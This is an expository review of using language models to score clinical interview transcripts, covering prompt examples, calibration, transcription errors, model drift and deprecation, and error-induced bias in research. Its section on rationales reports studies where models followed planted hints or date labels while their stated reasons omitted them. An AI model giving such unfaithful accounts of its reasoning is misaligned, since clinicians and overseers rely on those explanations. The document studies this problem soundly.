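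A company may tell a clinic that it has aligned its rater with expert examples. That could mean only that the prompt contains some examples, or that adding them changed the scores. This experiment shows that scores can change without coming closer to the experts'. In the aphasia study, worked examples also led Llama to mark far more words as informative without raising its kappa. A clinic can ask the company how well the rater agrees with clinicians when the examples carry false scores. If it agrees just as well as when the scores are real, the experts' scores are contributing nothing.

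Other evidence on examples is mixed. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that random labels barely hurt performance on a range of classification tasks, because the examples mostly conveyed the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels hurt performance considerably when the examples resembled the case being classified. In the autism study, a fixed rule picked the example children regardless of how closely they resembled the child being rated, so several closely matched examples might have worked better. The study's result also applies only to examples in a prompt, and fine-tuning on scored transcripts would need a separate test.

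### Scores bunched in the middle

When the model read the full transcript, its main fault was giving nearly every child the middle score. It gave 37 of the 40 children a 1 for social response. For stereotyped language it gave 31 children a 1, although the clinicians had given 31 a 0.

The probabilities behind the scores contained more information than the scores themselves. Their probability-weighted average had a mean rank correlation of 0.54 with the clinicians' scores, compared with 0.36 for the scores the model wrote out. Batch calibration uses these probabilities to correct for the model's general preference for one answer. In essence, the software averages each answer's probability over all the children and divides each child's probabilities by those averages.

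| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all children | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| One child | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Child divided by average | 0.67 | 0.86 | 2.00 |

The uncorrected answer for this child is 1, as it is for almost everyone. The correction changes it to 2 because the model assigned twice as much probability to a 2 for this child as for the average child.

The correction raised agreement from 0.30 to 0.46 without using any clinicians' scores. Lin and colleagues call the result exploratory, since they tried the method on the same 40 children after seeing the main results, and they showed the gain for only one of their two models. The correction also uses the whole batch, so a child's score could change depending on who else the clinic assessed that month.

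Qwen's agreement rose to 0.50 when the researchers used the clinicians' scores for the other 47 children to set cut-offs for each item on the probability-weighted average. Expert scores therefore contained useful information about the scale, but showing three of them in the prompt did not convey it. It is unclear how close 0.50 comes to human performance, because each child has only one set of clinician scores.

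### Errors in the transcript

Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, measured how transcription errors affect a model's scores. During a COVID-19 lockdown, 111 people in Scotland recorded themselves talking about their daily lives for a minute or two and completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which scores anxiety and depression separately from 0 to 21. Three small open-weight models estimated these scores from a manual transcript of each recording and from three automatic ones, which had 9 to 10 errors per hundred words. Each model rated every transcript three times.

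Phi-4's runs agreed with one another at an ICC of about 0.89 or higher on every kind of transcript, and Gemma-2-9B's at about 0.95 or higher. Llama-3.1-8B was much less stable. Between manual transcripts and the least accurate automatic ones, its ICC fell from 0.82 to 0.38 for depression and from 0.75 to 0.36 for anxiety. The fall from 0.82 to 0.36 given in the paper's abstract combines the manual figure for depression with the automatic figure for anxiety.

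Loweimi and colleagues suggest that transcription errors amplified the randomness in Llama's answers. They also found systematic differences between its three runs on the least accurate transcripts (p = 0.04 and 0.03), although the runs had identical inputs and settings and should have differed only by chance. These results may be due to chance, since one or two small p-values are to be expected in 24 such tests. A technical fault in one run, such as misread answers, could also explain them, and more runs would help to settle the question.

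Averaging the three runs hid part of the drop in Llama's reliability. For anxiety, its ICC fell from 0.75 to 0.36 for a single run, but only from 0.90 to 0.63 for the average of three. The extra noise alone would lower the correlation between Llama's average and the questionnaire from 0.45 to about 0.38. The observed correlation was 0.34, so noise explains roughly two-thirds of the drop in correlation.

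Stable scores can also lose accuracy. Gemma's runs agreed almost perfectly throughout, but the correlation between its scores and the depression questionnaire fell from 0.48 to 0.38, about twice Llama's drop. A clinic that checked only self-consistency would have missed this decline.

Phi-4's correlation for anxiety rose from 0.47 with manual transcripts to 0.50 with automatic ones. Loweimi and colleagues attribute this to the speech-recognition software, which tends to leave out hesitations. The prompt told the models to look for "erm", and Phi-4 cited it as a sign of anxiety more often than any other word. The explanation is plausible, but a change of 0.03 among 111 people could easily be chance. Deleting every "erm" from the manual transcripts and changing nothing else would test the explanation.

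In *Reading Between the Lines* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), software transcribed audio diaries by people who hear voices and made 14.5 errors per hundred words. The error rate rose somewhat with the severity of the speaker's thought disorder (rank correlation 0.24). A model rating coherence from such transcripts could therefore be least accurate for the patients who most need to be identified, or its ratings could appear to measure thought disorder when they partly measure transcription errors.

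A wrong word in a transcript can also change its meaning. Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*, had models score two speech items from another autism assessment on 163 recordings of young children. One child said "A cookie!", the transcription software wrote "I'm cookie", and the model treated this as an unusual way of referring to oneself.

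Labels showing whether the child or the examiner was speaking improved the models' accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons. On the verbal exchanges item, one model's accuracy rose from 16 to 34 percent, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Examples in the prompt did not help consistently. Four examples raised the best model's accuracy on verbal exchanges by about 4 points but slightly lowered it on the other item. A clinic with limited time would probably gain more from checking who said what than from adding examples.

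Random noise may matter less than these cases suggest. The ADOS-2 team also wrote artificial sessions in which they could change one feature at a time, and compared each change with adding the same amount of ordinary text. Random character errors had no clear effect, but mixing in episodes of a different severity lowered the rank correlation with the intended scores by 0.36 for Qwen and 0.34 for DeepSeek. For items that count how often a behaviour occurs, making one episode in four atypical moved the score more than 40 percent of the way to the score for four atypical episodes.

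### Evidence in the transcript

Many LLM raters quote the transcript to support a score. Suppose a model gives a man the highest score for sleep problems and quotes him saying "I haven't slept properly since March". He may not have said those words, or they may not justify the score. Even if he did and they do, the model might have given the same score without them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) makes this distinction for models that cite documents, calling a citation correct if the source supports the answer, and faithful only if the answer depended on the source.

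Loweimi and colleagues prompted each model to list the keywords that had influenced its scores, then searched for those keywords in the manual transcripts. They found 93 to 95 percent of Phi-4's and Gemma's keywords and 77 to 81 percent of Llama's. Llama's keywords were often clinical phrases such as "social withdrawal" instead of the speaker's own words.

They also compared the models' keyword lists with the Jaccard index, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five words with two in common score 2/8, or 0.25. The average index between models ranged from 0.07 to 0.25, although the models' scores correlated at up to 0.87. The models therefore ranked people similarly while citing mostly different words.

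A correlation and a Jaccard index have different scales, so the size of the gap between these figures means little, although the paper treats it as a measure of how far scores and evidence diverge. The index also counts "worried" and "worrying" as different words. A better comparison is between repeated runs of the same model. Llama's own keyword lists for depression overlapped at only 0.21 between runs, so a clinician who ran it twice would often see a different set of reasons.

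Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EviDial*, asked whether a transcript contains enough evidence to justify a score. A panel of LLMs judged the evidence insufficient in 83 percent of 2,744 combinations of a person and a depression symptom. The evidence was sufficient for 74 percent of the combinations in one source, a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews, but for only 2 percent in the other, E-DAIC, the collection on which Lin repeated the depression experiment. The lack of direct evidence in E-DAIC may be one reason the configurations disagreed so much there, since the models had to guess or infer.

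Models can match the recorded answer even when the transcript does not justify it. Three lightweight commercial models each correctly predicted whether the symptom was present in 52 of 87 cases. All three were right about the same 42 cases, but the transcript justified the answer in only 8 of those. Requiring a decisive quotation did not help. With the requirement, 47 to 54 percent of all predictions were correct but unsupported, compared with 48 to 49 percent without it.

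The panel was a weak judge, since its individual LLMs reached the right verdict at most 28 percent of the time on passages the researchers had edited so that the verdict was known, compared with at least 80 percent for people. But human annotators who checked 120 of the combinations agreed with the panel on about three-quarters of them, and using their judgements hardly changed the share of correct predictions that lacked support. An unsupported answer can also be a sensible inference, since someone who sounds hopeless throughout an interview may well be sleeping badly, but a clinician still needs to know that nobody asked about sleep.

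### Evidence that changes the answer

Researchers can test whether a cited passage affected a model's answer by removing the passage and running the model again. Most work of this kind uses medical exam questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 questions and quote the words supporting each step of their reasoning. Blanking out the words for one step changed the answer about 10 percent of the time. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) tested six other models by removing one cited clinical concept at a time, and 23 percent of the removals changed the answer.

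The models may still have used the other 77 to 90 percent. Suppose a rater flags anyone with at least two of three signs (poor sleep, hopelessness and loss of appetite), and a patient has all three. Removing any one sign leaves her flagged, so by this test, all three would count as irrelevant, even though the decision depends only on them. Afolabi and colleagues therefore describe their figure as a lower bound.

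The same point may explain why removals changed 40 percent of wrong answers but only 21 percent of correct ones, a result that Bolla and colleagues find paradoxical. They suspect that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But an easy question usually contains several clues to the right answer, so losing one doesn't change the answer. Removing clues in pairs would help to separate the two explanations, as would recording the probability-weighted score, which can change even when the final answer stays the same.

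Adding something irrelevant avoids this problem, because a model that responds to it has clearly been influenced. When Afolabi and colleagues added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 74 to 85 percent of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, but ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a task closer to rating. Six older models chose the better of two texts, each labelled as dating from 1950 or 2025. Swapping the labels on factual answers changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, and its written reasons never mentioned the dates. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates for factual answers, but their choices shifted by at least as much. A "referred by the crisis team" note at the top of a transcript might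 affect a severity score in the same way. A clinic can test this by removing the note and rerunning the model.

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. Other models then predict its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The gain is measured as

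share of possible improvement = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the accuracy of predictions from 80 to 84 percent, they supply 20 percent of the possible improvement. Explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, supplied between 11 and 37 percent. A model's own explanations were more useful than those written by another model that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information the other model lacks. However, 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

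A model's stated reasons therefore tell us something about what drives its answers, but they leave out a good deal and are occasionally quite wrong. None of these removal or prediction studies used speech transcripts. Mayne and colleagues used short descriptions with a handful of facts, and an explanation of an hour-long interview could leave out far more.

### Reading a rationale in the clinic

A clinician can use a rationale to find passages worth reading. Software can check that each quotation appears in the transcript, but the clinician has to check who said it and what it refers to, since a patient's remark about her mother's insomnia, or about her own insomnia ten years ago, is not evidence of a current sleep problem. It also helps to look for evidence that the rationale leaves out.

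These checks can expose a baseless score, but a convincing rationale is little reason to trust a score. In the autism study, the model's stated reason described a different level from its score in only 2 percent of cases, while 55 percent of its scores differed from the clinicians'. The researchers also had the model cite the lines it had relied on. Lines it attributed to the child often came from stretches where the examiner did most of the talking. This happened about as often with correct scores (47 percent) as with wrong ones (46 percent), so spotting it would not have helped anyone find the wrong scores.

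Asking a model for a rationale can affect its rating. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that requests for explanations sometimes make models less accurate. A clinic that validated its scores without rationales should therefore repeat the validation before it starts requesting them.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing the faithfulness of stated reasons in a separate experiment instead of by grading their text. For an LLM rater, the developer could remove the cited passages from a few hundred transcripts, remove random passages of the same length from copies of the same transcripts, and report how much more the scores change when the cited passages are removed. A clinician who doubts a score can run the transcript several times with and without the quoted passage. If the average score hardly changes, the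 rating may depend on something else in the interview, and the clinician will have to read the rest of it to find out what.

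## When the scoring model changes or is withdrawn

A clinic can repeat a test only while it has access to the same model, and the provider of a closed model decides how long that is. The provider can also change the service while the clinic is using it. This can cause drift, a change over time in the scores the service gives the same transcript. Scores also vary between runs of an unchanged model, so researchers need to know how much they vary before calling a difference drift.

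### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence of drift comes from models that OpenAI has long since replaced. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime; half were. Another was to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval, which takes only simple arithmetic. Both prompts asked the models to reason step by step. The table gives the share of correct answers.

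| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

In June, GPT-4 classified about 99 percent of the numbers as not prime and was right half the time. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, even the March version was right only 59.6 percent of the time. Most of the drop therefore came from a change in how the model responded to one instruction. An LLM rater prompted to weigh the evidence before scoring could change in the same way.

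GPT-3.5 improved on the happy numbers task by about 18 percentage points between versions, but 77 percent of its answers changed. An average score can therefore change much less than the individual answers. Chance explains little of this, because when Chen and colleagues asked the same version again, only 2.8 or 7.0 percent of its answers changed (reported in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*).

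These results show that large changes can happen, but they don't show that such changes are typical. Chen and colleagues chose simple tasks to demonstrate drift, and they cite the ChatLog project, in which most changes on common tests were below 5 percent. They also compared two dated versions, so a user who had requested the March version by name would have continued to get it until OpenAI withdrew it.

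Users of undated model names have no such protection. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, which OpenAI can redirect to newer versions. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Daily and weekly variation in GPT-4o

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested whether the performance of a dated model version varies with the hour or the day of the week. From August to October 2025, their software gave the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours. The prompt and settings stayed the same, with the temperature at 1. The software scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

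The average score was 0.632, with no upward or downward trend over the three months. Tschisgale and Wulff used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves of different lengths. They attribute 20.3 percent of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly patterns. Together, these patterns moved the average by up to 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. They suggest that providers may save computing power at busy times, for example by sending requests to a compressed copy of the model. They did not test this explanation, which would require a comparison with a model running on a private computer.

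The evidence for a rhythm is weaker than these figures suggest. The analysis covered about 88 wave frequencies, and a frequency counted as significant if its strength exceeded 95 percent of the values from randomly shuffled data. Chance alone would make about four frequencies significant, and the researchers found six. The averages also varied hardly more than random answers would. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of

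0.260² / 10 = 0.0068

The six significant frequencies had a combined power of 0.00139. If that is 20.3 percent of the variance, the total variance is 0.00139/0.203, or about 0.0069. Two of the waves, at 7.3 days and 21.0 hours, are close to the periods the researchers expected, so a small rhythm remains possible.

The study therefore gives stronger evidence that this snapshot was stable on average than that it varied with the working week. The study also used only one question, and nobody has run the same experiment with transcript ratings. Tschisgale and Wulff advise researchers to spread their requests evenly over a week. A clinic could instead score a few stored transcripts many times at busy and quiet hours, and change its scoring schedule only if the average scores differ.

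### Changes behind an unchanged name

A change in the model is only one possible reason for a change in a service's scores. A name such as "gpt-4o" is an alias, which the provider can point to a new set of weights. An article in Elephant in the Lab calls what such a name refers to "a fluid service, not a static product". It adds that analysis programs such as NVivo and MAXQDA now send text to these services, so people who use the programs also depend on OpenAI or Google for stable results.

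The provider may also change its hidden instructions. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, explain that most chat services add the provider's system prompt before the user's request. If the provider adds a sentence telling the model to be cautious about medical judgements, severity scores might fall even though the model's weights have not changed. Some chat services also adapt to a user's earlier conversations, so one patient's transcript might affect the next patient's score.

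A stricter safety filter would leave more scores missing, probably for the most disturbing transcripts, as the Rorschach study illustrates. Finally, the provider may change the serving software, the hardware or the numerical precision of the weights. A change of this kind altered a fifth of the decisions in one of Lin's comparisons.

A dated snapshot is meant to fix the model's weights, but the other components can still change. Michaelov and colleagues note that providers of closed models rarely disclose the software and hardware they use, so a researcher who sees scores shift usually can't tell which component caused it.

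The clinic can still detect the shift. Kaplan recommends treating the test like a laboratory scale, which technicians check against itself before they trust it. If a clinic scores 100 stored transcripts twice on the same day, the average difference should be about zero. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the average is 1/√100, or 0.1 points. An average rise of 0.5 points when the clinic rescores the transcripts the next month would then be clear evidence of drift. A rise of 0.1 points would not be, but the clinic still couldn't rule out a drift of 0.3 points, because the 95 percent interval would run from −0.1 to 0.3.

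The clinic should also look at the spread. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation of the differences grows from 1 point to 3, some patients' scores have risen and others' have fallen.

The check has to use the same settings as the clinic's routine scoring. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested it for unsafe behaviour. With reasoning on, its answers looked much like those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A clinic that checks its model with reasoning on and later switches reasoning off to save money might likewise expose a change in the model that the earlier checks had missed.

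### Which models are still available

The next table covers the main OpenAI models in the studies above. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page as it stood in August 2026 and from the list that OpenAI had published by mid-November. The date for the earliest GPT-3.5 versions comes from a user's table in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

| Model | Used above to rate | Version | Status in early December 2026 |
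|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Cinderella and laundry accounts | March and June 2023 | shut down 13 September 2024 |
| | | November 2023 | shutdown date 28 September 2026 |
| | | January 2024 | shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 | the same accounts; diary memories | March 2023 | shut down 26 March 2026 |
| | | June 2023 | shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | | January 2024 preview | shut down 26 March 2026 |
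| | | April 2024 | shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | story recall; picture descriptions; therapy | May 2024 | shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
| | | August and November 2024 | available until 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | depression | April 2025 | available until 14 January 2027 |
| o3-mini | symptoms in people at risk of psychosis | January 2025 | shutdown date 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-5 | trauma symptoms | August 2025 | available until 11 December 2026 |
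| GPT-5.1 | psychiatric interviews | November 2025 | available until 1 April 2027 |

The November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes the models with September and October dates. Researchers can therefore no longer expect to rerun the GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 ratings of the Cinderella stories through OpenAI's standard service, although anyone with Llama 3's weights can rerun its ratings. Researchers can repeat a GPT-4o study until 14 January 2027 if the study used the August or November version and the paper names that version. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

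If researchers store a model's outputs, others can check the original analysis even when nobody can rerun the model. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, so anyone can recalculate their accuracy figures, even though the March 2023 versions can no longer be tested on new questions.

The shutdown date also depends on which service a researcher used. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own service, and in June 2026 it listed retirement dates of 1 October 2026 for GPT-4o and 14 October for GPT-4.1 mini. It listed October 2027 for GPT-4.1 mini on its separate service for the US government. OpenAI (2026) set 13 February 2026 as the retirement date for both models in the ChatGPT app but left its service for software developers unchanged. Yim and colleagues used GPT-4o in the app, so they would have lost access to their rater months before someone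 who used the same model through a program.

Clinics may have little time to prepare. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini only three months ahead. The recommended replacement can also change. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5 in August, then GPT-6.1 Sol in November. A clinic that had promptly validated GPT-5.6 Sol would have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended as the replacement.

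Other parts of a configuration can disappear with the model. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they came from. Several users in the forum thread resented this because they had spent a long time tuning theirs. OpenAI is also withdrawing its transcription models whisper-1 and gpt-4o-transcribe on 26 February 2027. A clinic that relied on them would then get different transcripts as well as different ratings.

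### The dispute over closed models

In the *Nature Reviews Psychology* comment *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) argue that closed models put the transparency and reproducibility of psychological research at risk. They want psychologists to prioritise open models and report their LLM use in a standard way.

Michaelov and colleagues argue that a result from a model is useful to others only if they can learn something from it about later runs of that model. With a closed model, nobody outside the company can be sure that the next run uses the same system, or whether a result came from the model or from the filters and instructions around it. Closed services also tend to withhold the probabilities behind an answer. This matters for ratings because the batch calibration in the autism study depends on those probabilities.

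They advise using an open-weight model whenever possible, and think reviewers may reject a paper that draws conclusions from a closed model without addressing these problems. They accept closed models for showing that something is possible, for finding solutions that people can check, and for studying the effects of widely used products. By that standard, the Mannheim study is good evidence that a language model can rate a psychiatric interview about as well as a typical junior clinician, though it is a weak basis for predicting what the same service will do next year.

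The best argument for closed models is accuracy. GPT-5 estimated trauma symptoms better than Llama 3.1 70B. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) compared four closed and three open-weight models on nine tasks that involved classifying business and social-media texts, and a closed model performed best on six. If an error means that a clinic overlooks a patient, permanent access to a model may not make up for its lower accuracy.

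Closed models are also easier to use, because a small clinic may have no computer that can run a large model and nobody to maintain one. Dated snapshots partly address the objection about stability. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have been available for more than two years when it shuts down, longer than many studies last, and its average score on the physics question showed no trend over three months.

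Michaelov and colleagues reply that researchers should not choose a closed model on reported accuracy alone, because they can't be sure of getting the same system that was tested. They also point out that several companies offer cheap access to open-weight models, so users don't need their own hardware. The argument about hardware is convincing, at least where privacy rules allow a clinic to send transcripts to another company. The argument about accuracy is less convincing, because a clinic can measure a service's accuracy on its own transcripts and do so again every month.

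Much of the disagreement arises because Michaelov and colleagues are concerned with conclusions about models, whereas psychologists who rate transcripts usually want conclusions about people. If trained raters scored a sample of the same transcripts and the model agreed with them, that agreement still supports the model's existing scores after it is withdrawn, just as human ratings remain usable after the raters leave. But no one can score new transcripts on a withdrawn model's scale. A clinic that follows patients for years therefore has a much stronger reason to choose a model with open weights than a researcher who scores a fixed set of interviews once.

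### What a stored model secures

A clinic that stores a model's weights can see every instruction the model receives and record the full set of probabilities. It can also keep using the model if the developer changes or withdraws it. The researchers in Trier can still run their copy of Llama 3.1 8B, although Microsoft listed its hosted version of the model for retirement in June 2026. A clinic that pays a company to run an open-weight model may lose access if the company stops hosting it, but the clinic can run the same weights elsewhere.

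The weights alone do not determine the scores, so the clinic also needs to keep the rest of the configuration. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording where and when the researchers downloaded the model, and reporting the hardware and software. They also suggest storing a copy of the model that others can use, if the licence allows it. The clinic can score 20 transcripts, store the probabilities, and check that a new computer reproduces them before using it for patients.

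Researchers cannot tell from stored weights what a model was trained on, though a few developers also release the training data, as with the OLMo and Pythia models. Storing a model also preserves its errors, so one that gives talkative people higher depression scores will still do so in ten years.

### Choosing a backup before the shutdown

A clinic or research team that prefers a closed model can prepare an open-weight replacement in advance. Cheng and colleagues developed a procedure for this, called SILICON, to achieve "robust reproducibility", the ability to reproduce a set of labels after the original model is no longer available.

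Before comparing models, the researchers try to remove other sources of error. Raters label a sample independently, discuss their disagreements and revise the written rules until they agree well on texts they have not seen before. On six tasks, rules developed this way raised GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels by 0.1 to 0.5 compared with unrefined rules. Raters who helped write the rules also agreed with one another better than raters who only received them, with an average kappa of 0.61 against 0.23 in one task. The researchers then choose one prompt and use it for every model. Without these steps, a poor result from the replacement model might reflect vague rules or unreliable human labels.

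Next, every model labels the same texts, and the researchers record whether each label matches the human one. They compare the models by logistic regression:

log odds of a match = α₀ + α(m)

Here α₀ describes the preferred closed model, and α(m) is the difference between it and model m. Because all the models label the same texts, the calculation accounts for differences in difficulty between texts. Cheng and colleagues accept an open-weight model as a backup if the 95 percent interval for its α(m) includes zero. They report that every task where a closed model ranked first had at least one such backup.

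Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than it sounds, especially with samples of the recommended size, typically 100 to 200 texts. Suppose a closed model matches the human labels on 114 of 150 transcripts and an open one on 105. Both match on 90, so the closed model alone is right on 24 and the open one alone on 15. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a standard error of

√[24 + 15 − (24 − 15)² / 150] / 150 = 0.041

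The 95 percent interval runs from 2 points in the open model's favour to 14 in the closed model's. The open model would pass, although it might be 14 points less accurate. The results include a similar case, sorting customers' messages by intention, where the best closed model had a kappa of 0.43 and the best open one 0.25, yet an open model still passed. This is partly because the regression uses exact matches instead of kappa. A clinic should decide beforehand how much loss of accuracy it will accept, and use the backup only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

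Two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. A study that needs labels of a certain quality can switch to an equally accurate backup, but a clinic comparing a patient's score this month with her score in spring also needs to know how the two models' scores relate. If the rater is part of a regulated medical device, the clinic may also need to meet other conditions before it switches.

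### When a score rises from 8 to 11

Suppose a patient's depression score was 8 out of 24 in March and 11 in September, and the clinic's cut-off for a follow-up appointment is 10. The clinic changed models between the two scores. To link the two models' scales, it uses the new model to rescore 100 stored transcripts from other patients. It already has the old model's scores for those transcripts, so it can do this even after the old model has shut down.

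| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 3.5 |

The new model scores people 2 points higher on average. Subtracting 2 turns the patient's 11 into a 9 on the old scale, so her score appears to have risen by 1 point instead of 3, and she is still below the cut-off. If the differences between the two models' scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average shift is 3/√100, or 0.3. The clinic therefore knows the average shift to within about 0.6 points.

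It knows much less about the shift for this patient. For about 95 percent of people, the shift would lie within 2 ± 5.9 points, or roughly between −4 and 8. Her 11 could then correspond to an old score of anything from 3 to 15, which is consistent with any change from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 7. Rescoring thousands of transcripts would estimate the average shift more precisely but would hardly narrow this range, because the range reflects the interaction between person and model, as in Lin's study.

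Subtracting the same 2 points from everyone can also be wrong on average at the ends of the scale. The new model's scores are less spread out, so the clinic can match the standard deviations as well as the averages:

old-scale score = 10 + (5 / 3.5) × (new score − 12)

The patient's 11 then becomes 8.6. For a new score of 19, the formula gives 20 but simple subtraction gives 17, so subtraction would underestimate the severity of the clinic's most severely ill patients. Both methods assume that the stored transcripts come from patients like the ones the clinic now treats. If the clinic has also changed its transcription software, it has to transcribe the old recordings again before rescoring them, or the conversion will account for the new scoring model but not the new software.

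Rescoring this patient's own March transcript is better because the clinic then doesn't need to assume that she resembles the other 100 patients. If the new model gives it a 10, her score has risen by 1 point on the new scale. If the old model is still available, the clinic can also use it to score the September transcript. A score of 10 would mean a rise of 2 points on the old scale. Her score would then be slightly higher in September under both models, but her March score would pass the cut-off under only one of them.

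A rise of 1 or 2 points may be due to chance. If repeated runs on the same transcript have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single scores has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.8 points. Averaging ten runs for each transcript reduces this to about 0.9 points.

Rescoring can therefore remove most of the effect of the model change and reduce the random variation. It can't show which model's scale is more accurate, since the old one may have been scoring everyone 2 points too low. It also can't show that the patient is more depressed, because she may just have talked more about her symptoms in September. To find out whether she is, the clinic needs a measure that stayed the same between March and September, such as a questionnaire she completed both times.

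## How rating errors alter research findings, and how human labels correct them

When researchers use an LLM rater to compare groups, such as treated and untreated patients, the accuracy of any one person's score matters less than the accuracy of the group averages. Errors on single transcripts can cancel out in an average, but a comparison is only safe if the errors are the same on average in both groups:

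difference in model scores = true difference + (average error in treatment group − average error in control group)

### When one group talks more

Suppose a trial of a treatment for depression has two groups of 400 people. The treatment lowers depression by 2 points on a 24-point scale and makes people more willing to talk. Like many of Lin's configurations, the LLM rater tends to overrate depression in talkative people, by about 1 point for every 500 words they say.

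| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| True average score | 12 | 10 |
| Average over-rating | 2 | 4 |
| Model's average score | 14 | 14 |

The benefit does not show up in the model's scores at all. If the treatment had made people more talkative without affecting their depression, the model's averages would be 14 and 16, and the treatment would seem harmful. With a standard deviation of 5 points in each group, that false difference would be more than five times its standard error. A larger trial would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

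Errors can vary with diagnosis too, for example when transcription software makes more mistakes with patients' speech than with healthy people's.

Purely random errors average zero in both groups, so they don't change a 2-point difference between the groups on average, but they do spread the scores out. If the true scores and the errors each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the total standard deviation is 7.1. The effect then shrinks from 0.40 standard deviations to 0.28, and the researchers need twice as many patients to detect it. With yes-or-no labels, random errors shrink the difference itself. If a rater mislabels 15 percent of the true yeses and 15 percent of the true noes, true rates of 50 and 30 percent appear as 50 and 36 percent.

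Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to compare random labeling errors with errors that depended on treatment. In the simulation, a new drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. Labels that were 85 percent accurate, with random errors, gave a coefficient of 0.62. Labels that were 94 percent accurate gave coefficients further from the true value, 0.37 when most of the missed side effects were in treated patients and 1.43 when most were in untreated patients.

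They also rescored essays from a real trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young schoolchildren. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with scores from eight LLMs. Random error could explain much of the shortfall. If these effects are standardised, random error would reduce the estimate to about 0.32 (0.73 × 0.44) for the model whose scores correlated best with the human scores, at 0.73. But the largest estimate, 0.35, came from a model with a correlation of only 0.65, so agreement with human raters poorly predicted which model would come closest to the human result.

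### How often conclusions change

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

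For each hypothesis, the same regression was run once with human labels and once with LLM labels. The LLM's conclusion counted as wrong if its labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, failed to show one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 31 percent for the best models to 50 percent for the smallest.

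Each of these percentages is the average of two error rates, not the share of hypotheses that came out wrong. GPT-4o found a false difference for 26 percent of the hypotheses without a real one and missed or reversed 36 percent of the real differences, which averages to 31 percent. Random labels would have averaged 53 percent, so the smallest models were hardly better than guessing.

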